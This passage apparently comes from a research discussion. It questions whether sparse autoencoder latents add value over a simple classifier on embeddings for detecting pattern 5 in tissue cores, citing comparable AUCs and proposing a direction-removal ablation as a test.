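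Much of the maps' accuracy may come from the labels rather than the sparse autoencoder. On 143 other cores, the simpler classifier on the full embeddings detected pattern 5 about as well as the latents did, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.969 versus 0.915 to 0.980. One advantage of the latents is that the grading network uses them directly, so researchers can switch them off and see what changes. But researchers could also remove the classifier's direction from the embeddings and measure how a grading network trained on those embeddings responds. If this affected the intended pattern just as selectively, the sparse autoencoder would add little to the test.
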